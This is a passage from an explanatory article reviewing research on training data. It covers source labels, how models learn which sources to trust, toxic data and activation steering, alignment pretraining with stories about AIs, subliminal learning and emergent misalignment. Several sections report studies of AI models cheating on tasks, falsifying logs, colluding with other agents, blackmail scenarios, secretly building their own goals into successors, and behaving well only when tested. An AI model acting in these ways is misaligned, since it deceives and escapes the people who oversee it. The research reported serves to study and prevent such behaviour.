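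The last row of the table makes the results harder to interpret. The same five tokens came before every document, so they contained no information about it, yet they produced about two thirds of the gain from detailed quality scores. Fan and colleagues found signs that the model used these tokens differently for text of different quality, as if it had developed its own rough quality label. Some of the benefit credited to metadata may therefore come from the extra tokens. The differences are also small. Averaging three runs makes the figures for the labels that beat ordinary training more reliable, but the comparison with ordinary training relies on a single run.

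The last part of a web address often summarises the page, so the model can copy words from it. This makes the training loss fall faster, but it has little to do with the source and doesn't necessarily teach the model anything. When the researchers used only the last part of the address, the loss fell almost as fast as with the full address, but the test average was 46.9, compared with 47.2 for the website name alone and 47.7 for the full address.

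Combining two good labels, the web address and the detailed quality score, helped a model learn faster at first, but by the end it was about level with an ordinary model. The researchers say they still lack a clear account of why metadata works.

They also tried putting the label after the document. The model has already read the text by then, so the label can't help predict it, and the model has to predict the label instead. Free descriptions of topic and format raised the average to 47.3, the same as when the descriptions came first, but web addresses and detailed quality scores barely helped. Predicting a label from the text also gives the model practice at inferring the source, the skill that Higuchi and colleagues found lacking. This might reduce the failure on short prompts, but neither group tested it.

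The 33% saving has been hard to reproduce. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, a model trained by Gao and colleagues' recipe, with a cooldown at the end, averaged 46.7 with five examples, no better than ordinary training. Fan and colleagues suggest that the different corpus, model and testing software may be responsible. Their own version, which spread the unlabelled documents through training, did show a benefit on the same corpus. Web addresses therefore probably do help there, but the size of the saving depends on the details of the training and testing.

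At least one much larger model uses source labels. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a 196-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company StepFun. Each training text began with a readable label stating its type, language, subject area and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model learned to predict the label as well as the text. After that, StepFun kept the labels but excluded them from the loss, assuming the model had learned to use them by then. StepFun cites the research on faster training as its reason for adding labels, but reports no comparison with a model trained without them.

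## Whether a model learns which sources to believe

A source label in the prompt can change what a model writes next. For example, adding a trivia site's web address to the prompt raised one model's test scores. A label in the training text could also change how much the model learns from that text, which would affect its answers even to prompts that have no label.

Krasheninnikov's *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* gives the example of a corpus containing a Wikipedia page that says "bgn" means Charles Darwin and a 4chan post that says "qwe" means Marie Curie, where neither word appears anywhere else. A person who knows both websites would be more likely to believe the Wikipedia page. A model does something similar if it answers questions about bgn as though bgn were Darwin, but is less likely to treat qwe as Curie. Treating a statement from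 training as true when answering related questions is called internalising it.

### Two tags

In *Meta- (Out-of-Context) Learning in Neural Networks* (2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this with random strings instead of websites, so that the model had no existing associations with them. They started with 4,000 famous people and six questions about each, such as when the person was born and what they did. For most of the people, they replaced the name in the questions with an alias, a random string of five characters.

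They also wrote definitions, each with a tag, an alias and a name. The tag was one of two random six-character strings, called the reliable tag and the unreliable tag here. Each definition was a separate training example, so it never appeared next to a question.

The researchers then trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages:

| Stage | People | Definitions | Questions and answers in training |
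|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | Reliable tag, right person | Yes |
| One | 1,000 | Unreliable tag, wrong person | Yes |
| One | 400 | None | Yes |
| Two | 400 | Reliable tag | No |
| Two | 400 | Unreliable tag | No |

For example, a stage-one definition with the reliable tag might link the alias xyz to Cleopatra, and the answers about xyz would fit Cleopatra. A definition with the unreliable tag might link abc to Socrates, while the answers about abc described someone who lived in the UK. (Of the remaining 800 people, half kept their real names and half never appeared in training.)

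The definitions in stage two introduced new aliases and new people. Nothing in the training data confirmed or contradicted these definitions, so only the tag distinguished the two groups. The researchers then asked the model untagged questions about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the person in the definition.

The model answered questions about aliases more accurately when the aliases had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 seeds, each with new aliases, new tags and a new split of the people into groups. The difference in accuracy was small but statistically significant, and they published its size only as a graph. It was much larger when they asked for the name behind an alias. They later called the effect implicit meta-learning, because the model had learned how to learn from each tag although nothing in the training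 loss directly rewarded this.

The training loss on the definitions was nearly the same for both tags, so the model learned to predict both kinds of definition about equally well. But the reliable ones had more influence on its answers to other questions. A test of whether a model can reproduce a training document would have missed this difference.

### Limits of the effect

The model still learned from statements tagged as unreliable. In stage one, it did slightly worse on aliases with a false definition than on aliases with no definition, so the false definitions were affecting its answers. When asked for the name behind an alias with a false definition, it never named the person the training answers described. Those answers were too vague to identify anyone, giving only the decade or century of a birth, for instance, and the false definition was the only text that supplied a name.

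A tag can also outweigh evidence about whether a particular statement is true. In another version, the researchers made the tags imperfect, so that some definitions with the reliable tag were false and some with the unreliable tag were true. When the tags were right only half the time, they made no difference. When they were right 95% of the time, the model internalised false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one. A model could therefore readily learn the occasional errors of a source that is usually right.

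The researchers also tried a third tag that had not appeared in stage one. On the question asking for a name, the model apparently internalised definitions with this new tag even more than those with the reliable tag. The new tag should have had a weaker effect if the model had learned to favour the reliable one, so this suggests that the gap between the two original tags comes at least partly from learning less from the unreliable one. However, this order reversed when the researchers combined the two stages into one, so the result doesn't support a firm conclusion.

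The researchers tried all six orders of tag, alias and name. On the question asking for a name, the effect appeared only when the name came last. One reason is the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", so a model trained to predict an alias from a name may not be able to supply the name when given the alias. The order alias, name, tag also failed on this question, presumably because the model predicts the name before it reaches the tag. That order did produce a weak effect on the ordinary questions.

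Larger models generally showed the effect more clearly. Among GPT-Neo models, an older open family, only the larger ones showed it, and only the largest did on a harder set of questions about books and films. T5-3B, a Google model with a different design, gave unclear results, and it showed no effect on the book and film questions when trained in two stages. But a model doesn't have to be large to show the effect, which also appeared, weakly, in a tiny model trained from scratch on a number puzzle, and in an image classifier.

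### Why a tag might change learning

The explanation that Krasheninnikov and colleagues investigated most closely concerns gradients. The gradient of an example lists how the loss on it would change with each weight, and training takes a small step in the opposite direction. If $g_D$ is the gradient for a definition, $g_Q$ the gradient for a related question and $\eta$ the size of the step, then training on the definition changes the loss on the question by approximately

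$$\Delta L_Q \approx -\eta \; g_D \cdot g_Q$$

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the product $g_D \cdot g_Q$ is positive and the loss on the question falls. When the gradients are unrelated, the product is close to zero, and the model can learn the definition without getting better at the question.

According to the gradient-alignment hypothesis, stage one brings the gradients of reliable definitions closer to those of their questions, so that in stage two, an update on a new definition with the reliable tag also improves the model's answers about it. The researchers measured the gradients after stage one, before the model had seen any of the new definitions, and found that the gradients of new definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with those of their questions.

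This is only part of an explanation. According to the formula, better alignment is nearly the same thing as an update on the definition helping with the question, so the measurement mostly confirms that the effect is present before stage two begins. It does not explain why stage one produces the alignment. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the cause is a known tendency of small-batch training to favour weights for which different batches have similar gradients. The effect weakened as they made the batches larger, and it practically vanished when each update used the whole training set. But the model also did worse on everything else with large batches, so that result is hard to interpret.

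Alternatively, the model might store both kinds of definition and retrieve only the reliable ones when answering. To test this, the researchers trained linear probes on the model's activations recorded while it answered questions. With the standard word order, the probes could not identify which tag an alias had come with, or even whether it had a definition. The model therefore probably does not check the tag when it answers, though it might still retrieve information only from wherever it stores reliable definitions.

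A simpler interpretation is that the model learned to read one tag as "is" and the other as "is not". Krasheninnikov objects that this would explain how the model uses a tag in a prompt, but not why the tag changes what the model learns from an update.

### Newspapers and novels

Real documents seldom carry such clear tags, but their style hints at their source. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether style affects what a model learns. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting biographies in different styles, such as those of a newspaper and a novel. They trained Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 on five versions of each biography, then compared the probabilities it assigned to short, plain statements of the conflicting facts.

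| Comparison | Statements on which the model favoured the first style |
|---|---|
| Newspaper or novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report or novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper or social media | 60.7% |
| Correct or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper or scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media or novel | 50.2% |

The model's preference for newspapers over novels ranged from 55.0% for employers to 80.1% for birth dates, where 50% would mean no preference. The preference was still 64.8% when the researchers wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, so the model was not just matching the style of the test.

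Since each style had the same number of biographies, the preference must come from something the model had learned earlier or from the texts themselves. Li and colleagues propose that during pretraining a model learns which features mark text that agrees with the rest of the corpus, and then learns more from text with those features. They tested this by adding invented newspaper names to the biographies. For some people, they also included biographies that named no newspaper but supported one newspaper's version.

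When the extra biographies supported two groups of newspapers equally, the model showed almost no preference between them. When most of them supported one group, the model also favoured that group's claims about people who had no extra biographies. It could even learn a preference based on whether a newspaper's volume number was above or below 1,000. The model already preferred newspaper style to novels. Extra biographies removed that preference when they supported both equally, and reversed it when nine in ten agreed with the novels.

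These results show that agreement with other documents can create a preference, but they don't show that LLaMA 2 came to prefer newspapers this way. Novels may be harder to learn facts from. One of the test biographies in the novel style began "Once upon a time" and said the city of Paris gave birth to its subject, while the newspaper version stated the date and place directly. The model also learned faster from the formal styles when there were no conflicting facts, which is consistent with either explanation.

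### From experiments to pretraining

Neither group tested its idea in the pretraining of a large model. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe their datasets as toys and leave a test on real training data to future work. The closest evidence is the preference for newspaper style, which probably reflects ordinary pretraining, but the researchers measured it only through later training on text about invented people.

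The effect may be weaker in practice. In the main experiment, the tags were always right, while real websites publish a mixture of true and false statements. The batches were also much smaller, with 256 examples of at most 64 tokens each, or about 16,000 tokens, compared with 4 million to 8 million for Olmo 3. If small batches cause the effect, it might be much weaker at that scale. On the other hand, a real corpus has far more documents from which to learn how websites differ. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that a meaningless marker helped a model learn from useful biographies, this time in training from scratch, which makes some effect more plausible.

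Even if the effect does occur in pretraining, it favors sources that agree with other documents, which are not necessarily the accurate ones. Where most documents repeat the same misconception, a website that repeats it will look more reliable than one that corrects it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could mislead a model in this way.

### Judging sources in a prompt

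A chatbot that searches the web has to judge sources differently, because the software puts the pages it finds into the prompt, usually with their addresses. The model can compare these pages directly, which it cannot do with documents it read at different points in training. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put definitions directly before the questions in training, their model learned to use the reliable definitions and ignore the rest, including for new aliases.

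Commercial chatbots have had less specific training. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models invented documents in the style of websites ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to a fan-fiction site, each labelled with a source. The prompts also contained irrelevant documents and an instruction to disregard untrustworthy documents. In the first of three tasks, only an unreliable document had the answer, so the model was supposed to reply that it did not know. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document gave different answers. In the third, the model had to write a factual summary without using the unreliable document.

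These are the failure rates when the unreliable document was fan fiction. The last two columns are averages across three reliable sources, *Britannica*, *The New York Times* and Wikipedia.

| Model | Only fan fiction has the answer | Two answers conflict | Writing a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 26.3% | 39.0% |
| o4-mini | 96.7% | 3.9% | 37.9% |
| o3 | 99.8% | 4.7% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 10.7% | 13.8% |

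OpenAI's o3 nearly always chose the better source when it had two, but it almost always repeated the fan fiction when it had no other source. All the models could rank the sources correctly when asked, but they failed to act on that judgement. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, then included a grant programme from the story in its summary.

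Some of the failures are less serious than they look. When the researchers inserted conflicting details into pairs of real news articles, Gemini failed in 24% of cases, but it answered "I don't know" in 22%, so it seldom chose the wrong article. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, well behind today's best.

More recent tests have had mixed results. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models clearly prefer more credible sources when documents in a prompt conflict. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues instead tested how a source affects a model's own answer. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5, a question with a numerical answer, then told each model that a named news site had given another figure and asked again. The models moved towards the new figure by nearly the same amount whether or not the site was reliable, and a site's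 popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability. Newer and larger models were better at resisting false figures but no better at distinguishing sources. Several simple instructions helped, including asking a model to rate the site's reliability before answering.

The two findings are compatible because a model can choose the better of two documents and still give too much weight to a bad document that appears alone. The SMeL Test found the same pattern.

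Telling a model how reliable a source is does not always make it weigh the source correctly. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), multiple-choice questions came with a prediction and a statement of how often the predictor was right. Two models, Gemma and Qwen, shifted substantially towards the predicted answer even when the stated accuracy was 0%, which should have ruled that answer out. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Gemma's rate of adopting a wrong answer rose from 1.3% to 58.6% as the source's stated reliability rose from 20% to 90%, while Claude's rose from 2.6% to 20.3%. Following a source described as 90% reliable may be reasonable, but the same statement affected the two models by different amounts.

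Ahdritz and Kleiman suspect that pretraining is part of the cause, because models without source labels have to learn to tell sources apart mainly by style. Training with web addresses might help, but the models trained that way in earlier research were small and lacked modern post-training, and Ahdritz and Kleiman did not test them.

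## Documents that teach something other than what they say

The experiments so far mostly measured whether a model repeats or believes what its documents say. But training changes the weights in whatever way makes a document more probable, and the same change can affect behaviour the document never mentions. Sometimes the effect is the opposite of what a reader would expect.

### Offensive text and easier steering

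In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model less offensive by adding offensive text to its training corpus, though removing such text seems the more obvious method. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on posts from 4chan and C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They kept the web text at about 20 billion tokens and varied the posts from 0% to 25% of the corpus, in steps of five percentage points.

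Each model then continued 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets. Toxigen's prompts concern groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people, and Real Toxicity Prompts consists of unfinished sentences that tend to draw offensive endings. An automatic rating service scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. Adding more 4chan posts to the training data made the models more toxic, up to a share of 20%.

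The researchers then tried to steer the models away from toxicity. A transformer contains many attention heads, small components that each combine information from earlier tokens. For each head, they looked for a direction in its activations that separates toxic text from harmless text. While a model was writing, they shifted the activations of 30 heads away from toxicity, at one of three strengths.

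The table compares the model trained without 4chan posts with the model whose training corpus was 10% 4chan posts. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text, which rises if steering makes the model's predictions worse in general.

| 4chan posts | Steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
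| None | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| None | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| None | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

On Toxigen, weak steering of the model trained with 4chan posts worked better than strong steering of the model trained without them, and did much less damage. The advantage on Real Toxicity Prompts is doubtful. Medium and strong steering harmed the model trained with 4chan posts more than the other model, so it is fairer to compare results at similar losses. The model trained with the posts had a toxicity score of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, while the other had a score of 13.3 at a loss of 2.88.

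Steered models whose training data contained more than 10% 4chan posts were more toxic than the steered model with 10%, but still less toxic than the one with none. Ordinary post-training gave a similar pattern. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the Toxigen score was 38.9 for the model without 4chan posts, 27.5 for the model with 10% and 29.3 for the model with 20%. After training on example answers alone, the scores differed much less, at 39.3, 37.6 and 38.2.

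Li and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough examples of a concept to represent it distinctly. A network has more features to represent than its activations have dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of feature $i$ as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length 1. If a feature's entanglement is 0, changing it affects no other feature, and if it is 1, changing it changes at least one other feature just as much. If toxic text is rare in a corpus, toxicity may share its direction with a common, harmless feature, and steering against one would then disturb the other.

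Researchers tested a tiny network with 12 features and only four dimensions. When one group of features was rare in the training data, it was more entangled than the rest. Its entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added examples.

The evidence from the larger models is weaker. The researchers trained a probe on each of the 384 attention heads to classify texts as toxic or harmless. When 4chan posts made up 25% of the corpus, the probes' average accuracy was only 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval). But more of the probes were very accurate, and steering uses only the heads with the most accurate probes.

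A clearer representation can't be the whole explanation, because the models kept getting better at detecting toxic text up to 25%, while steering worked best at 10%. The 4chan posts also differ from web pages in many ways besides toxicity, such as slang and short replies, and the experiment does not show which difference mattered. The result still fits the earlier finding that models trained only on safe text were less safe under ordinary sampling.

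### Stories about AI

Training data also includes text about AI systems, such as science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on how AI systems might deceive people. A chatbot is told that it is an AI, so it might behave like the AIs in those documents. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model is one that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it.

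*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on at least 550 billion tokens. The first used an ordinary corpus. For the second, the researchers used a list of keywords to remove most text about AI, which affected about 9% of the corpus. The other two used the ordinary corpus plus about 1% artificial documents, written by other language models, about AIs in high-stakes situations. These AIs behaved badly in the documents for one version and well in those for the other.

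The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either build in its developers' goals or secretly build in its own. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts, and the artificial documents covered the situations in them. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and no artificial documents were based on them.

These are the shares of bad choices before and after post-training. The "after" figures are for the model with a system prompt telling it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

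| Corpus | Before, covered | Before, textbook | After, covered | After, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Most AI text removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, which extended to the textbook questions and survived post-training. The documents about badly behaved AIs had a small effect before post-training, raising the score from 44.7% to 50.8%. A model picking at random would score 50%, so this rise could mean the model had become less sure which option to choose, not that it had come to prefer the bad one.

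After post-training, the model trained on stories of badly behaved AIs made fewer bad choices than the ordinary one with all four system prompts the researchers tried. They suggest this may have the same cause as the 4chan result, which is that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target.

The outcome was different when the documents were introduced later. Tice and colleagues trained another version on the stories of badly behaved AIs only during midtraining. It made bad choices on 67.2% of the covered questions before post-training and 42.3% afterwards, still worse than the ordinary model. For a version trained on the stories even later, the rates were 73.5% and 42.6%. These late versions were also trained on only about a tenth as many of the artificial documents, so both the timing and the amount could matter.

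Pretraining is expensive, and the researchers trained each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. For reasons that remain unexplained, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs throughout pretraining began to make fewer bad choices early in midtraining, although its corpus still contained the same proportion of those documents.

Some positive stories are more useful than others. The researchers also tried adding a friendly AI companion to old novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, but this worked much worse than documents about specific high-stakes choices. The novels are mostly plot and scenery, and their situations have little in common with the test questions.

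### A larger model and more realistic tests

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, repeated part of this experiment on a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model the company released in 2025. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens), a second on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither.

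All three then went through post-training on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. This included reinforcement learning, in which the software rewards answers that pass a check. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order. The differences were smaller than in the first study, and even smaller on the textbook questions. All three models chose the good option much more often than the earlier models had, which left less room for improvement.

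The ranking did not hold in seven tests of chat behaviour, which included real conversations likely to lead to deception. The model trained on examples of well-behaved AIs and the one trained on examples of badly behaved AIs scored about the same on five of the tests. The first did better in a scenario that gives a model a reason to blackmail someone, and the second did better on questions that require sustained concern for people's wellbeing. Both did at least as well as the third model on every test.

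In some tests the models acted as agents, for example on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. On average, the three models did not differ significantly. The one trained on well-behaved AIs colluded with other agents and falsified logs the least, but did worst on a test of checking long documents.

### Why the two studies differ

The simplest explanation is that the documents taught behaviour in a narrow set of situations. In their main results, Tice and colleagues tested for misalignment only with multiple-choice questions, which closely resemble the documents. Their models might have shown the same limits if the researchers had tested them as agents, but models of that size could not yet act as agents well.

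Later training probably matters too. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning improved all three models on most of the chat tests, and had a larger effect than the choice of documents. The experiment also started with midtraining, so it doesn't show what the same documents would do if a model trained on them throughout pretraining.

Since both kinds of document helped in some of the chat tests, the subject of the documents may matter more than how the AIs in them behave. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about misalignment makes it more salient to a model, so that later training can correct it with fewer examples. The researchers also raise the possibility that the documents made the models better at recognising tests, and that the models behaved better only while being tested.

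Geodesic Research, the organisation behind the original study, has since written that alignment pretraining is not a "one-size-fits-all solution" for models that go through commercial post-training. It still considers the approach useful and says that leading companies have adopted such techniques. OpenAI's test was also limited to one set of fictional scenarios. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) instead used documents that discussed the principles a model should follow. Two models with identical later training adopted different values depending on which principles their documents had discussed.

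Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* how fragile such effects can be. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents describing an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. In one version, the AI follows a charter with rules for sharing out the work fairly, and in the other it picks the cheapest crews.

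Both models then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. In test cases where the two conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the lowest price 92% of the time. The examples were the same for both, so the earlier documents must have determined what each model learned from those examples.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the lowest price only 46% of the time. Yet the first model could still recite the charter and described itself as preferring rules to profit, about as often as before.

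The effect was also weaker with reinforcement learning. In a smaller model, the charter documents raised the rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points when the later training used example answers, but by only 8 points when it used reinforcement learning. This fits OpenAI's result, but Baines and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once, and their invented world is much simpler than a real assistant's work.

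### Preferences hidden in numbers

Text can also change a model's behaviour when a reader can find no connection between the two. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered what they called subliminal learning, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe as follows:

1. The researchers give a model a system prompt saying, for example, that it loves cats. This model is the teacher.
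2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers.
3. They train a second copy of the model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the system prompt.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student model often names the teacher model's favourite animal. It may reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", although its training examples contained only requests for numbers and the numbers themselves.

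Cloud and colleagues proposed an explanation that depends on the two models having the same starting weights. A simplified version goes like this. Say the teacher differs from those weights by a small change $\Delta$, which gives it its love of cats. On a prompt $x$, this changes the model's raw scores by about $J_x \Delta$, where the matrix $J_x$ lists how each score responds to each weight. If the student trains to match the teacher's scores on that prompt, its first step is $\delta = \eta J_x^\top J_x \Delta$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Then

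$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta \, |J_x \Delta|^2 \geq 0$$

The result can't be negative, so whatever the prompt is about, the first step never moves the student away from the teacher and usually moves it closer. But the formula does not determine how large the movement is, or whether it includes the part of $\Delta$ that produces the teacher's preference for cats. The argument no longer applies if the student has different starting weights, because its matrix $J_x$ is then different.

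In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the teacher and student models need to have in common. They used small base models, mostly with 160 million parameters, and repeated the training with many settings. They counted a transfer only if the student gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than did every student trained on numbers from a teacher with no such preference.

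| Teacher and student | Runs with a transfer | Median rise in probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different network designs | 14% | 2.5 points |

Sharing the starting weights therefore helps a great deal but is not essential. The simplified argument can't explain the transfers in the last three rows, so there must be at least one other way for a preference to pass between models.

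A teacher model that favors an animal may also produce certain numbers slightly more often. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the lists with random draws that matched only how often the teacher had begun a list with each number. In the smaller models, these artificial lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original lists' effect, but in a set of models with 1 billion parameters they produced only 5% to 36%. So the lists do contain information about the teacher, but a person reading them would have no reason to notice it.

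How strongly a teacher model expresses a preference does not fully determine how much of it the teacher passes on to a student. In a related experiment, teachers learned from artificial documents to express a love of bears. Students then trained to match the teachers' probabilities on ordinary text, a common way of training a small model from a larger one. The teachers expressed about the same fondness for bears whether the statements about bears came at the start or the end of each document, but the students picked up much less of it when the statements came at the start.

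### When the preference does not transfer

Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on the system prompt. They trained students on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, with a system prompt saying "You are ChatGPT". With the same prompt in the test, one student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about animals. When the prompt instead said that it was Qwen, which is the model's real name, the figure was 0.9%, below the 8.9% measured before training. (These figures include some answers of "wolverine", because the software only checked whether the answer contained the letters of "wolf".)

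Some preferences did not transfer in the experiments. A preference for dolphins had no effect on students based on Qwen, and Meta's Llama 3.1 did not pick up the preferences tested. The set of numbers the teacher produced also mattered more than the seed used to train the student.

The transfer also depends on the training method. Researchers often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction that is added to them. The rank sets how many independent directions the correction can take. Nief and colleagues found that the transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when training could change all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA.

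Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The best step size for training depends on the rank. When they tuned it separately for each rank, the peak in the middle disappeared and the lowest rank gave the strongest transfer. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that loved cats, a student with a rank of 1 named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change. These are the best results from several step sizes, so they show what is possible rather than what a typical developer would get.

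LoRA doesn't seem to be essential. Penalizing large weight changes also strengthened the transfer, as did adding more lists. With enough lists, even a student whose weights could all change picked up the preference, although it needed orders of magnitude more lists than a student trained with rank-2 LoRA. Repeating a small set of lists did not have the same effect. Tang and colleagues also found transfer without LoRA in their small models.

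Feng and colleagues suggest that restrictions on training favour simple solutions. With few restrictions, a student model's predictions can be adjusted separately for thousands of number patterns. Under tighter restrictions, one small change has to account for all of them, and the simplest may be to make the student more like the model whose preference for cats shaped the lists, even though the lists never mention cats.

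### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In subliminal learning, the training text contains no sign of the trait. In a related effect called emergent misalignment, the text is visibly bad but concerns only one subject. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code became misaligned on subjects unrelated to programming. OpenAI built on their work by training GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance. The retrained model gave a misaligned answer when asked for ten quick ways to make money, a subject that none of the car examples had covered. The original GPT-4o began its answer with freelance work and selling things.

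The mixture account's explanation is that a model can become more likely to give bad car advice either by learning wrong facts about cars or by becoming more like the kind of writer who gives harmful advice on any subject. The second change affects many more answers. It may also have happened in Joshi and colleagues' experiment with Alpaca, where training on false answers made the model less truthful on unrelated questions.

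The broad change need not be harmful. Nief and colleagues cite another experiment by Betley's group in which models trained on outdated nineteenth-century bird names sometimes behaved as if they lived in that century. The list was accurate for its period and contained no instruction to imitate anyone.

The context around bad examples can change their effect on a model. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied models that learned to cheat for rewards during training. These models also became more misaligned in other ways, while models that never learned to cheat did not. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, so that it no longer implied the model was a bad actor, the models that cheated ended up about as well aligned as those that never had.

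The researchers then put the same idea into documents instead of prompts, training a model on artificial text that presented this kind of cheating as compatible with being aligned. The model adopted the belief and defended it in debates and under hostile questioning, but it still became misaligned when it later learned to cheat. Tice and colleagues similarly found that their documents about well-behaved AIs did not prevent emergent misalignment.

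Restricting how far training can change a model has opposite effects on the spread of misalignment and of hidden preferences. Feng and colleagues cite research in which a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions kept misalignment confined to the subject of the training examples. In their own experiments, similar restrictions made hidden preferences spread more. They suspect the difference depends on how complex the trait is, but their tests of this are preliminary.

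## What later training and instructions change

A base model can continue a question in the style of an encyclopedia, a forum or a page of homework. Post-training makes a helpful assistant's reply far more probable than these other continuations after almost any prompt. This moves the model's outputs away from the average of its corpus, since few ordinary documents consist of a program politely answering questions.

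### One voice among many

The example answers at the start of post-training work like a small extra corpus in which the same assistant answers every question. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) cites an experiment in which only 1,000 good examples brought out strong abilities in a model. The model probably had those abilities already, since it could hardly have learned them from so little text.

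Rewards usually come next. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model that writes hate speech when someone asks for it. A human rater marks the answer as bad, and the resulting update makes such answers less likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the model's earlier predictions. With that penalty, the ideal result of the training is

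$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_0(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $p_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ before this training, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and raters give one point to any direct answer and zero to any other response. Suppose also that one point makes an answer 100 times as likely relative to the responses that get zero. These figures are invented.

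| Continuation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, Canberra | 18% | 86.5% |
| Direct answer, Sydney | 2% | 9.6% |
| More quiz questions | 80% | 3.8% |

Direct answers rise from 20% to 96%, but Canberra is still nine times as likely as Sydney. If the raters also gave no points for the wrong answer, Sydney would fall to 0.1%. However, raters can check only a tiny fraction of what a model knows, while they can judge the tone of every answer they see. This is one reason post-training can thoroughly change tone and refusals but leave most factual knowledge unchanged.

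Real training only approximates the formula, and it can have effects that nobody wanted. CSET describes how changes to post-training made ChatGPT more sycophantic in April 2025, and OpenAI had to withdraw the new version. In April 2026, two post-training processes combined to make GPT models mention goblins oddly often, which could not have been predicted from how often goblins appear in the corpus.

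### Where a model's biases come from

People who have just considered whether to spend more than 74% of a budget on something tend to choose a higher figure than they otherwise would. Psychologists call this anchoring, and language models show it too, along with many other cognitive biases. Itzhak and colleagues tested whether such biases come from pretraining or from the example answers that models are trained on afterwards.

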